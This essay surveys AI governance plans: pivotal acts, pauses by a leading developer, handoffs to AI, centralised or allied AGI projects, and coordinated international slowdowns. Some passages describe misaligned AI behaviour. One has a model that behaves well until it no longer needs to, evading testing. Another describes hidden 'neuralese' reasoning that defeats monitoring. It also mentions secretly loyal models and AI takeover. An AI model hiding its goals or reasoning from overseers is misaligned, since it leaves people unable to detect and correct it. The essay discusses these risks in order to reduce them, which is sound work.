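Yudkowsky's side can reply that governments may never act, and that hostility is worth accepting if the alternative is extinction. That reply works only for a team that is very likely to succeed. A team that announces a pivotal act and then fails makes its rivals faster and warier without making anyone safer. Secrecy would not help much, since hundreds of employees would have to keep the plan secret.

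Critch's objection applies to much of Plan C. Greenblatt and Larsen list four ways the world might avoid a misaligned superintelligence after the pause. The leader might find an alignment method with so little overhead that competitors adopt it willingly. It might outpace them. It might persuade governments to bar competitors from building such systems, or to make everyone use its method. Or it might sabotage them, for example by hacking their projects or even taking over the world. Sharing a low-overhead method threatens nobody. The other three alarm rivals more when they think the leader is more likely to succeed, and rivals can't tell in advance which of the four the leader will choose.

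A milder idea is that careful developers should succeed without forcing anything on anyone. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* lists "successful-but-careful AI projects" as one of four ways to reduce the danger. Even this idea was highly controversial among people worried about AI, many of whom assumed such projects would do more harm than good.

### Whether the lead is long enough

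Published guesses about the size of the lead are similar: three to nine months in *AI 2027*, two to nine in Greenblatt's ladder, and one to twelve in the roadmap. The same few people wrote all three, so the agreement is less reassuring. Kokotajlo's six months is the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. The leading company probably has a shorter lead over its nearest American competitor, and it can use only that shorter lead for a pause unless the competitor also stops. This is why the merger matters so much in *AI 2027*.

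Kokotajlo thinks that three months is far too short, and that alignment will probably take more than a year. His main reason is that the worst failures may be hidden. An AI system that knows it is misaligned can behave well until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't rely on testing it, fixing what they find and testing again. They may also have to stop more than once on the way to superintelligence and repeat a training run with a different design, which would add to the delay.

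Safe designs may also be slower. Today's models do much of their reasoning in written words, which makes it harder for them to plot without being noticed. A model that passed on its thoughts as raw internal signals, which researchers call "neuralese", might be much more efficient but would defeat some of the best safety methods. If it were five times as efficient, Kokotajlo says, a developer who insisted on readable reasoning would be working at one-fifth the efficiency. A rival that did not require readable reasoning would then catch up sooner.

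The best reply to Kokotajlo is that AI will do the work. He imagines a billion AI researchers thinking a hundred times as fast as people, so each would do 25 years of thinking in three months. But he assumes these researchers are already honest, and he expects producing them to take a couple of years of ordinary science. Even with their help, he allows a few more years for the rest of the work. Anyone who expects a three-month pause to be enough must therefore believe that the first trustworthy AI researchers will be easy to get. Some people in the companies do believe this, and today's evidence can't rule it out. If Kokotajlo is right, however, Plan C mostly just improves the odds somewhat in a bad situation.

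The American lead is longer than it looks because Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, through both theft and imitation. When American companies slow down, Chinese ones do too. Greenblatt and Larsen consider the extreme case in which China advances mainly with leaked American models and methods. An early American slowdown would then use up almost none of the lead, and American companies could just match China's pace. But the same poor security would ruin a later pause, because whoever stole the models could keep developing them.

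### Whether the leader would spend it

Even a long lead does not help if the leader uses it to get further ahead. The roadmap assumes a company willing to slow down, but Greenblatt and Larsen do not expect a real company to follow it. In *AI 2040*, AI Futures predicts that the winner of the race will not slow down on its own to reduce the danger. AI Futures suspects that the heads of the leading companies keep racing because each believes he would use the power more responsibly than his rivals.

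That belief makes the plan less likely to work, because a leader who thinks the nearest competitor is careless or malicious will want a wide lead before pausing, and the lead will never feel wide enough. A rival that seems more dangerous gives a careful company a better reason to be in front, but also a better excuse for not stopping. People outside the company could not easily tell whether it had honestly judged that it was too early to pause or had broken its promise.

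There are some signs of willingness to slow down. Kokotajlo was encouraged when AI companies' employees asked in their July letter for governments to be able to slow development, and when OpenAI and Anthropic called the request reasonable. But the employees wanted a way to slow every company, and the September calls were also for a coordinated slowdown. A company can sincerely support that and still refuse to give up its own lead while others keep going.

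Greenblatt and Larsen discuss a more drastic choice, which they call self-immolation. The leader would stop, let its competitors overtake it, put everything into safety research, and give the results to whoever reached superintelligence first. This would show governments that the company was serious about the danger, and it would avoid concentrating power in the company's hands. Greenblatt and Larsen think that chief executives would almost certainly refuse, and they note that the usual excuse, that competitors would not use the research properly, is self-serving. But they find it plausible that people will look back on self-immolation as the obviously right choice.

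### Why a fast handover tends to become an AI handoff

At the end of the pause, the trusted group has powerful systems but only a small lead over its competitors. If people continue to make every important decision, the group's work has to wait for them, and a competitor that lets AI run its research can move faster. Greenblatt and Larsen therefore recommend that the company hand over to its AI systems as soon as they are competent and seem trustworthy enough. The AIs would then do almost all the work of building their successors, deal with outside threats, and make the strategic decisions.

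People outside the group might accept a handover because they trust the group's judgment, but within months the group would be relying on the judgment of its AI systems. The group would still have chosen and trained those systems, but it might end up in command only in name. A plan meant to keep AI under human control would then end with a few people choosing which AI to rely on.

Greenblatt and Larsen see a deliberate handoff as the safer version of something that will probably happen anyway. They expect companies to increase capabilities too fast and to keep people nominally in charge for too long, until those people can no longer follow what is going on. A company that sets the conditions in advance can at least check whether its systems meet them. The argument is sound, but it only compares two kinds of handoff. It does not show that handing off is better than staying paused, though a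 company with rivals months behind can't stay paused for long.

Most other ways out of the pause need more time than Plan C allows. Greenblatt and Larsen consider whole brain emulation, which would run human minds on computers so that people could keep up with AI. With very low confidence, they guess that it would take three to five years and an enormous effort, even with powerful AI to help. That makes it very hard under Plan B and almost hopeless under Plan C. The group could instead gain time by using AI it still controls to build a military advantage. This would keep humans in charge for longer, but it would also give rivals a very clear reason to attack.

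### The dispute over "handoverism"

In late November 2026 this technical question became a public dispute. On the 25th, Axios published a report about opinion inside Anthropic that cited an old company slide. According to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, the slide described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Mowshowitz traces the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubts that Anthropic's management ever fully approved it. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* names Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta among the rival executives who resist handing society's decisions to AI.

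Amodei denied favouring any such thing. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it decides faster and better than democracy, but that even if they were right, legitimacy and self-determination should come first. He thinks the same argument applies word for word to government by AI. An Anthropic spokesperson added that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, according to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. Amodei also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control while their products were no different from his.

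Mowshowitz confirms that the denial fits Amodei's earlier public statements, and Axios relied on unnamed sources. Amodei separates governing, which he would leave to people, from tasks such as driving a car or designing a drug, where he often welcomes more automation. The handoff in Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap falls between the two. Although an AI that decides how the leading company should deal with its competitors doesn't hold public office, its decisions could determine who governs.

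Amodei is more cautious than the roadmap about the most important task, which is building one frontier model after another. Anthropic said in early November that it does not expect Claude to be able to do this safely without meaningful human supervision. Greenblatt and Larsen's default plan is for AI to do nearly all of that work. If Amodei means to keep people involved, he needs some way to stop a competitor that removes them from the process.

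His colleague Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, also rejected the charge. The policy writer Dean Ball had put it more sharply, calling handoverism the industry's "silent consensus". Boaz Barak of OpenAI proposed an alternative in which people use AI to monitor AI, and aligned systems stay far enough ahead to keep misaligned ones from becoming dangerous. Mowshowitz admires Barak's post but points out that the scheme needs a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set one. Mowshowitz concludes that the companies know how unpopular a handoff would be and have no better plan. He considers every alternative worse, except not building superintelligence at all.

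Mowshowitz's conclusion is harsh, but the debate has mostly been about what executives want, and competition may matter more. An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle, but for decades the organisations that embraced AI have done best, and they tend to give more and more of themselves over to it. An executive can hate the idea of rule by machines and still approve each small step towards it. Apollo Research has called for companies to report to the government how much of their AI research they have automated, which would help whatever the executives believe.

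Amodei has also said who should receive control, and his answer fits badly with a fast handover. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* quotes a CBS interview in September in which he was asked whether he would give up the technology to the government. He said he would give it to the right combination of governments, because a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. Pressed on whether he meant handing over Anthropic, he retreated to "some kind of joint governance" by elected governments, which he said would take years. A leading company would have only months, and if it had to hand over control before such a body existed, the only candidates would be its own management and whichever government could act first.

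## The case for a single project under public control

The joint governance Amodei describes would come too late if a company had to hand over control within months. Supporters of a single public project therefore want to merge the frontier developers under one or more governments before anyone has a decisive lead.

### Why merge the developers

AI companies say that they would like to go more slowly and spend more on safety, but that a rival would overtake them if they did. If they mean it, a merger removes this obstacle. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a global version, in which a single project could balance progress against safety research as its members saw fit. Competition can also weaken promises a company has already made. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that Anthropic's safety policy of October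 2024 allowed the company to lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A project without domestic rivals would have less need for such a clause.

Others argue for public control on grounds of legitimacy. Belfield (2025) suggests in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that advanced AI may change society so deeply that its development requires democratic consent. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control.

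Public control can also mean much less than nationalisation. Kalash, in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, favours small government stakes in AI companies, with limited voting rights and held by a separate fund. He worries that a government acting as shareholder, customer and regulator at once might shield the companies from its own rules. Small stakes would give the public a share of the profits but would not change the race to build advanced AI.

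R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety. That is a reason for suspicion, but governments did keep control of nuclear weapons, and few people regret that. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, said in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI talk about government intervention to escape legal liability and steady their finances, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026). Neither Anthropic's Dario Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman had proposed nationalisation.

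### One Western project or several

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote the most detailed comparison in December 2024 for the research group Forethought. They ask what would change if the West (by which they mostly mean the United States) had one AGI project instead of several. They call their work a rough research note, and many of its conclusions depend on how China would respond.

A merger would reduce racing among Western developers. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can still compete and because regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies a reason to look for faults in one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. A fair comparison is therefore between a merger and well-regulated competition. After Trump's rejection of new guardrails in September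 2026, well-regulated competition looks less likely than it did when Hadshar and Davidson wrote.

A merger's effect on the race with China is less clear. A merger that sped up American development would lengthen the American lead, and so might allow a longer pause later. But China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps more efficiently, or try to hold the Americans back by blockading Taiwan, where the chipmaker TSMC makes its most advanced chips. Politics could also waste the extra lead, because stopping the project at the crucial moment will be very hard if a president has presented it to the public as the way to beat China.

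It is also uncertain whether a merged project would be faster. It would have more chips than any one company, but by Kokotajlo's rule of thumb for computing power, four equal developers merged into one would be only about twice as fast as each was alone. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could cancel much of that gain. One commenter on the analysis cited nuclear fusion, where many groups were learning quickly in the 1960s until the field centralised and progress became very slow. Another replied that the difficulty of fusion probably caused the centralisation, rather than the reverse. Someone who mainly fears loss of control might welcome a slow project anyway, provided that China's was no faster.

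A single project would have fewer systems to defend and probably the government's best protection. But it would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it earlier and try harder. If it grew very large, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies did. Hadshar and Davidson therefore expect centralisation to do more to protect model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. They also believe the government could protect several companies if it chose to.

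The effect on power concentration is much clearer. A single project would have more resources than any one company had, and no competitors with the expertise and incentive to expose its misconduct. It could keep its best systems to itself, since no rival would be selling anything similar. It would probably also be closer to the White House. Hadshar and Davidson worry especially about secret loyalties, AI systems that somebody has covertly trained to serve a particular person or group. Fewer independent experts would be in a position to find them.

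Careful design could help. The project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share slightly weaker models with private companies, which would adapt them and compete for customers. Hadshar and Davidson object that these arrangements would be policies, which a powerful project could abandon, whereas a company in a competitive market has to sell good products to survive. They had seen no plan that would stop the project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power.

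They conclude that centralising is probably net bad because it concentrates power, but that nobody should be confident either way. They would change their minds if only a single project could be secure enough, if regulating separate companies proved hopeless, or if China couldn't speed up. They think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

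They also reject the claim that centralisation is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but a second project can still be profitable if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train. An intelligence explosion might give the leader an unbeatable advantage, but a government could limit the gap without merging projects by requiring the leader to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best model.

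### Objections to their verdict

The strongest reply from commenters compares building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that contains both safe and disastrous systems. More projects mean more draws, and one disastrous system may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If five developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them does is about 23 per cent. A merged project with a 20 per cent chance would therefore be slightly safer than the five combined, even though it would be four times as likely as any one of them to build a disastrous system.

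The calculation overstates the case for centralisation. Developers use similar methods and would often make the same mistakes, so five projects amount to fewer than five independent draws from the urn. The calculation also assumes that safe systems elsewhere could not contain the disastrous one. Still, Hadshar and Davidson's analysis covers the urn only indirectly, as part of racing, although even a careful company adds a draw.

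Another commenter argued that security across several projects is only as good as that of the weakest. This is persuasive if the companies are close in capability, because a thief who steals any of their models gets something near the frontier. A third pointed out that the comparison should be made at the same level of capability, not on the same date. If a merged project reaches a dangerous capability a year earlier, it has a year less to build its defences. This counts against centralising, unless the project uses its lead to wait.

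One commenter doubted that regulation would restrain the companies, and added that if it did, the result would amount to centralisation anyway. Hadshar and Davidson's own example of regulation comes close to this, since a central body would have to approve any significantly more capable system. But several organisations would still have their own staff and models, and could expose one another's abuses.

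The deepest disagreement is about how likely AI is to escape human control. A reader who expects misaligned AI to take over will worry less about who nominally commands it. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 10 per cent, and acknowledge that they did not model the tradeoff. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent could accept most of their analysis and still favour a merger if they believed it would cut that risk substantially.

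### A national project and its safeguards

The simplest single project would belong to the American government, as in the congressional commission's proposal for a new Manhattan Project. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and Belfield expects strong legal and political opposition to seizing them. He also thinks the government lacks recent experience running anything on this scale, and that a partnership that lets the companies profit is more likely. The Defense Production Act might offer another route. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it could let the president monopolise the computing power needed for frontier training. This would effectively ban outside projects, though lawyers dispute whether the act grants that power.

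The original Manhattan Project is a poor model of accountability. Roosevelt's government paid for it partly through an account hidden from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress, and nobody debated the bomb in public before its use.

Drawing on interviews with experts, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features for a centralised government AI project: information escalation, pause protocols, an oversight board, audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a verification project, and a plan for automated research. She takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI.

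The project would need to report bad news quickly. Technical staff would report at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous capabilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would copy CRITIC, an urgent intelligence system that in its first year cut the time messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who thought the project was taking too much risk could object anonymously by having someone else present their case to a panel.

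Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run by contacting one designated person, much as any worker at Toyota can stop the production line. The designated person would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A halt of more than about an hour would need approval from more senior people, and eventually from the board. The president could order a halt too.

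The board would consist of civilian experts, with authority from Congress to forbid the training or internal use of a new model. Before each major step, the developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it. A team with no role in managing the risk would estimate it at each step, and an audit team would check whether the safety methods worked. The board would have no say in how the government used a model, because Hastings-Woodhouse did not want the board to become a centre of power itself.

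The remaining features concern more than the next model. The geopolitics division would track China's progress independently, because the developers have a reason to exaggerate it. It would also prepare for crises such as threats of war, stolen weights, or a coup by project insiders. Another group would develop ways to verify compliance with an international agreement to slow down, including controls built into chips. The plan for automated research would set a hard limit on how much AI could speed up the work, since a thirtyfold acceleration might require thirty times as much human review.

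These features would make the project much slower. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a convincing safety case for systems far more capable than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. A government that created the project to beat China would be under great pressure to override the board when a pause was needed. She also leaves the general problem of power concentration outside her scope. She says an internal coup may require an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which is of little use if the plotters command the military.

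### Sharing control among allies

Several governments might watch one another better than one government watches itself. Belfield ranks three kinds of Western project on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | Private companies | One national project | American-led allied project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
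| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

These are Belfield's own judgments. They suggest that a national project is the worst choice for anyone who fears war or the abuse of power. The allied project does best on everything except security and feasibility, but he expects that in practice Washington would consult its allies and make the decisions itself, and that allies could always leave. Their influence would then come mainly from the supplies they could withdraw, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan provide much of what American developers need for their chips.

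The philosopher Will MacAskill describes an international project to develop AGI, with formal votes, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join.

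The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares and the other founders 15 per cent together. Another 10 per cent would go to countries that keep the rules, half of it in equal portions and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23 per cent, but companies would have no vote. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom goes further with a model of open investment.)

Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders, so the United States would need the support of at least five of its eight partners. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits apply to its values and loyalties, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights.

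The rule about founders matters more than the rule about votes. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent and only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of the 77 votes, slightly more than two thirds, and could pass the first test alone.

MacAskill argues that a coalition is less likely than a single country to become a dictatorship, because few leaders of democracies want one. If each of nine leaders had a one-in-ten chance of wanting one, independently of the others, the chance that at least five did would be below one in a thousand. This is a good argument when it comes to major decisions, but the American president could make all other decisions without persuading anyone.

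The bigger danger is that the United States breaks the agreement once it has AGI. Half of the project's computers would be in the United States. MacAskill would give every founder a kill switch for the data centres, and split the encrypted model weights so that nobody could decrypt them without two thirds of the founders. The newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, acknowledges that the United States might plausibly refuse the kill switches. Each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. Split encryption would protect weights in storage better than weights in use, because a model has to be decrypted in some form to run.

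### What the project would monopolise

Merging all AI work would be hard to enforce and would sacrifice a great deal. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, MacAskill proposes a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at particularly dangerous abilities. The main one is automating AI research or chip design, because that would drive an intelligence explosion. Others include designing pathogens. His draft treaty sets the size threshold at 10^27 operations, which the treaty organisation could change as methods improve. Developers would need permission to exceed it and would have to let inspectors check that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research.

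The project would hire one or more private companies to develop AGI, and companies could still build and sell everything else. MacAskill wants governments to subsidise AI that helps people cope with rapid change, for instance by forecasting events or finding treaties that benefit both sides. Companies would have less reason to break the rules if they had a profitable legal business. Rival countries could buy useful AI, which would reduce their incentive to race to build AGI.

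The boundary would be difficult to draw. A model that is excellent at ordinary programming already has much of the ability needed for AI research, and a customer might retrain a permitted model until it had a forbidden ability. MacAskill compares the ban to the law on financial fraud, which works although nobody can define every case in advance. But courts deal with fraud after it happens, and by then a small group that secretly automated AI research might be beyond the reach of the law. A threshold based on computing power would also miss more models as methods improve, because the same abilities would require less computing power.

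Countries outside the project that followed its rules would get cheap access to some models, trade in AI products, their portion of the shares, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke the rules would lose all AI-related trade. The offer is generous compared with what they could expect from a race, but most of humanity would have almost no say in the project's decisions. MacAskill accepts that this is unfair but defends it as the most the United States might agree to.

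### Precedents for a shared project

MacAskill modelled his proposal on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began in 1964 with about 60 per cent of the votes but needed some allied support for important decisions. It accepted these terms although it could have built the system alone. An agreement in force from 1973 capped its share at 40 per cent.

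MacAskill also proposes starting with temporary terms that can be agreed quickly. Members would then negotiate permanent ones within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The comparison with satellites is weakest here. The United States could safely give up votes over satellites because its allies gained no power to threaten it. After AGI, the allies would be asking for concessions from a country that might no longer need their chips, money or consent.

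CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is another common model, because many governments share the cost of research there that none would fund alone. The model suits joint work on AI safety better than the development of a product with enormous commercial value. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites both CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus, and calls on countries other than the United States and China to pool their chips, data and researchers. This consortium would protect its members from dependence on the two leading countries. It would centralise development among its members, but would also add another developer at the frontier worldwide.

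### Who would run it, and how rivals would react

A project shared among governments is easier to trust, but it moves more slowly. MacAskill worries that bureaucracy could let competitors catch up, or lead to incompetent decisions that end in an AI takeover. He therefore gives the allies a say in only a few major decisions and leaves daily management to the United States. He considers the plan tentatively desirable, but has become more hesitant since he first wrote it. He now thinks an intelligence explosion may be milder than he had feared, and that ordinary commercial incentives may solve alignment.

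A government project would also look more threatening from abroad than a group of companies. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed mutual sabotage as a deterrent, object that a Manhattan Project for AGI assumes rivals would accept a lasting imbalance instead of acting to prevent it (quoted in Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*, 2025). Belfield replies that having allies in the project makes a surprise American attack less likely, since the president would have to persuade them to join it or hide it from them. The project would also have to tell its members about planned training runs, and could pass some of that information to China. This may reassure Beijing about American intentions. But Belfield counts a clear lead over China among the project's advantages, and Beijing would have good reason to fear such a lead whatever the intentions.

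Finally, the government in charge might be unfit to run the project. One commenter began writing a similar comparison of one project with several, but gave up after deciding that the Trump administration would probably appoint somebody who neither understood the dangers nor cared about them. Some evidence supports this fear. Rendall and colleagues note that the administration's cost-cutting drive in early 2025 targeted all probationary federal employees, which meant dismissing most of the government's AI staff, including people who worked on safety.

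Hadshar and Davidson observe that an incompetent government would do harm under either arrangement, since it would also regulate separate companies badly. Its incompetence would be more serious in a single project, though, because its judgment would replace everyone else's, whereas badly regulated companies would still have whatever caution they have of their own.

Supporters could prepare the institution now and wait for a better government to create it, but Belfield thinks that building it may take years or decades. *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, a note in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), suggests a stopgap in which the United States would pause frontier development for one month when AI crossed certain thresholds, and call other countries together to draft treaties. One month may be too short, since the first Intelsat agreement,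 on the simpler subject of satellites, took about two years to negotiate.

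## The case for slowing all developers and keeping power spread

A pause by one company or country can last only until the nearest rival catches up. If every developer slowed down together, that deadline would disappear, and nobody would have to put a trusted group in charge to gain time for safety work. People who favour this course therefore see an alternative to both a race and a monopoly. They would limit how capable the best AI may become and let many organisations build up to that limit.

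The fullest version of this case is Plan A, the main story of *AI 2040*, which AI Futures published in July 2026. *AI 2040* accepts that choosing the lesser evil is usually right, but refuses to back any contender in a race that, in its view, could easily end in extinction or global dictatorship. It recommends Plan A without expecting governments to adopt it, but tries to predict what would follow if they did.

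They present the plan as a year-by-year story because they think most policy proposals turn out to be unworkable when somebody tries to describe in detail how they would succeed. The test is useful, although the people who write a story also choose which problems appear in it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that its main rule is that the American government makes only good choices, while everybody else behaves naturally and cheats when it benefits them.

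### From a deal in 2029 to superintelligence in 2040

In the story, several alarming demonstrations of AI's abilities have convinced American officials by 2029 that they have lost control of events. They cannot slow their own companies without letting China get ahead, so the president proposes joint regulation to China. China's leaders agree, partly because they too fear social upheaval and cannot rule out extinction. They are also losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them. The deal is harder to sell in Washington because the United States would be giving up its lead.

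Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to be worth keeping even if the other side cheats as much as it can. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The two governments would first order these factories to sell new chips only to licensed customers, and would post inspectors there to check. They would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in giant data centres that use entire power plants' worth of electricity, and sales records should lead to many of the others. Alexander reports that AI Futures expects the search to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

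The chips then move to licensed data centres, where equipment shows each government what the other's computers are doing, and inspectors check that nobody has tampered with the equipment. Nobody has finished developing this equipment, but Alexander, who has recommended grants for the work, thinks finishing it would take one or two years. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) also describes workable ways to verify AI agreements, but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that contain AI, especially weapons. Plan A avoids much of that problem by concentrating on large data centres.

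In *Executive summary*, an outline of the plan, the blogger hardlyworking1 writes that nobody trains new models while the governments negotiate the details. In the early 2030s, the companies resume training under a shared ceiling on capability. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In return, companies have to publish their algorithms and safety results, so no company can keep a better method to itself. Buteau explains in *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments also auction permits for new computing power and robots, and pay the proceeds to citizens as a dividend.

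In the mid-2030s, the governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities once AI is about as capable as the best human experts. The companies don't fully trust these systems, so they keep them in heavily guarded data centres, where people and other AI systems monitor them. This containment would fail against a superintelligence, but according to the scenario, it can work at this level. Billions of AIs then do alignment research, while others work on problems such as curing diseases.

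Around 2040, when researchers are very confident that the systems are aligned, governments give AI the final say over a few powers that could cause a catastrophe, such as launching nuclear weapons. Human leaders still make ordinary policy. The AI systems start an intelligence explosion soon afterwards, but Alexander says he chose this timing only for the story, and that they should take until 2100 if they need to.

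So Plan A also ends in an AI handoff. Its supporters can answer that this handoff follows years of work on systems that people can still contain, whereas a company that pauses alone has only months for that work. It is less clear how widely power would stay spread afterwards. Alexander imagines that each country gives its AI its own values, or lets companies and individuals do so, and that the AIs then settle their conflicts through bargaining that humans cannot follow.

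### Why many equals might prevent a monopoly

Companies under a shared ceiling could stay close enough to check one another without having to hurry. Plan A lets dozens of companies reach the frontier, so no one company's managers would control the only very capable systems, and AI from one company could help monitor AI from another.

However, having more developers at the frontier increases the chance that one of them will make a disastrous mistake, which is a strong argument for merging them. Plan A can answer this argument only if the ceiling is low enough for the other developers to contain any one developer's failure. Nobody knows exactly how low that is, and dozens of companies would have a commercial interest in raising the ceiling.

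Power could also concentrate through ordinary economic growth. Suppose the American and Chinese economies started at the same size, then grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year respectively. Alexander points out that after ten years the American economy would be about nine times as large as the Chinese one, and America could easily crush China. The scenario's governments therefore confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor. Monitoring these zones is a much bigger task than counting chips, since inspectors would have to watch factories and laboratories as well as data centres.

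A government might also leave the deal once it had enough computing power to win without it. To deter this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side puts its data centres where the other can reach and destroy them. A government that breaks the deal would then lose the computers it hoped to use. One proposal would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although they are sovereign states with their own interests.

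Friedman also thinks the arrangement could cause a crisis, because exposed data centres cannot survive a first strike. A government that feared losing them might attack first or send troops to seize them, whereas a leader whose nuclear forces can survive a first strike can wait during a false alarm. The objection is strongest if one side could save its own computers while destroying the other's. If both sides were certain to lose everything, neither would gain much by striking first.

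Economic dependence on AI would create a further problem. By the mid-2030s, the data centres could be doing most office work, so destroying them would be a disaster for both countries. A threat to do so would be more frightening than in 2029 but harder to believe, because the country making it would also suffer.

### A longer halt

*AI 2040* also describes Plan S, a halt that some supporters want to last more than 25 years. AI Futures considers it a serious proposal that might be better than Plan A.

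In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty for a similar halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence, until people could develop it safely. The researchers acknowledge that people would go without some useful AI, the United States would give up its technological lead, industry and financial markets would bear costs, and inspections might leak secrets. They also acknowledge that the treaty could open some routes to authoritarian rule, although they think the present course is more dangerous in that respect too.

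Plan A's supporters prefer a shorter delay because several dangers grow with time. Governments may abandon the deal, a hidden project has longer to succeed, and better chips and algorithms make dangerous AI easier to build. Humanity also remains exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help prevent. Alexander thinks a delay of decades, though not centuries, would be acceptable if these last two were the only dangers of waiting.

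Much of the disagreement is about how to use the extra years. Some people who expect alignment to be extremely hard want time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people can work on the problem. Defenders of Plan A reply that enhancing a whole population would take at least 30 years and probably more than 60. Expert-level AI could do the research much sooner, if people can make it trustworthy enough. Anyone who doubts that AI can be made that trustworthy has a good reason to prefer the halt.

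Another variant would let algorithms improve but sharply limit how many data centres are built. One supporter guesses that tight limits on the supply of chips could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. People would have less AI to use in the meantime than under Plan A, which calls for building a great deal of computing power under inspection.

Plan A still aims for economic growth. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Alexander describes economies growing by more than 100 per cent in some years, long before superintelligence, and argues that the plan would bring cures for disease sooner than most enthusiasts for fast AI expect. These forecasts assume that expert-level AI is safe enough to use widely and extraordinarily productive. If it is much less productive, there will be less wealth to share and less incentive for other countries to join.

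### What the companies have proposed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees of frontier companies, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. Its 1,386 signatories argue that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that the effort can work only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse.

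The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the ability to hold back AI development "capability restraint". In *Paths and Waystations in AI Safety* (2025), he treats it as one of three things that safety depends on, along with progress in safety research and the ability to judge risk. The tools that the employees want would provide only capability restraint. A government with them could stop every company but might still not know when to do so or how to use the time gained.

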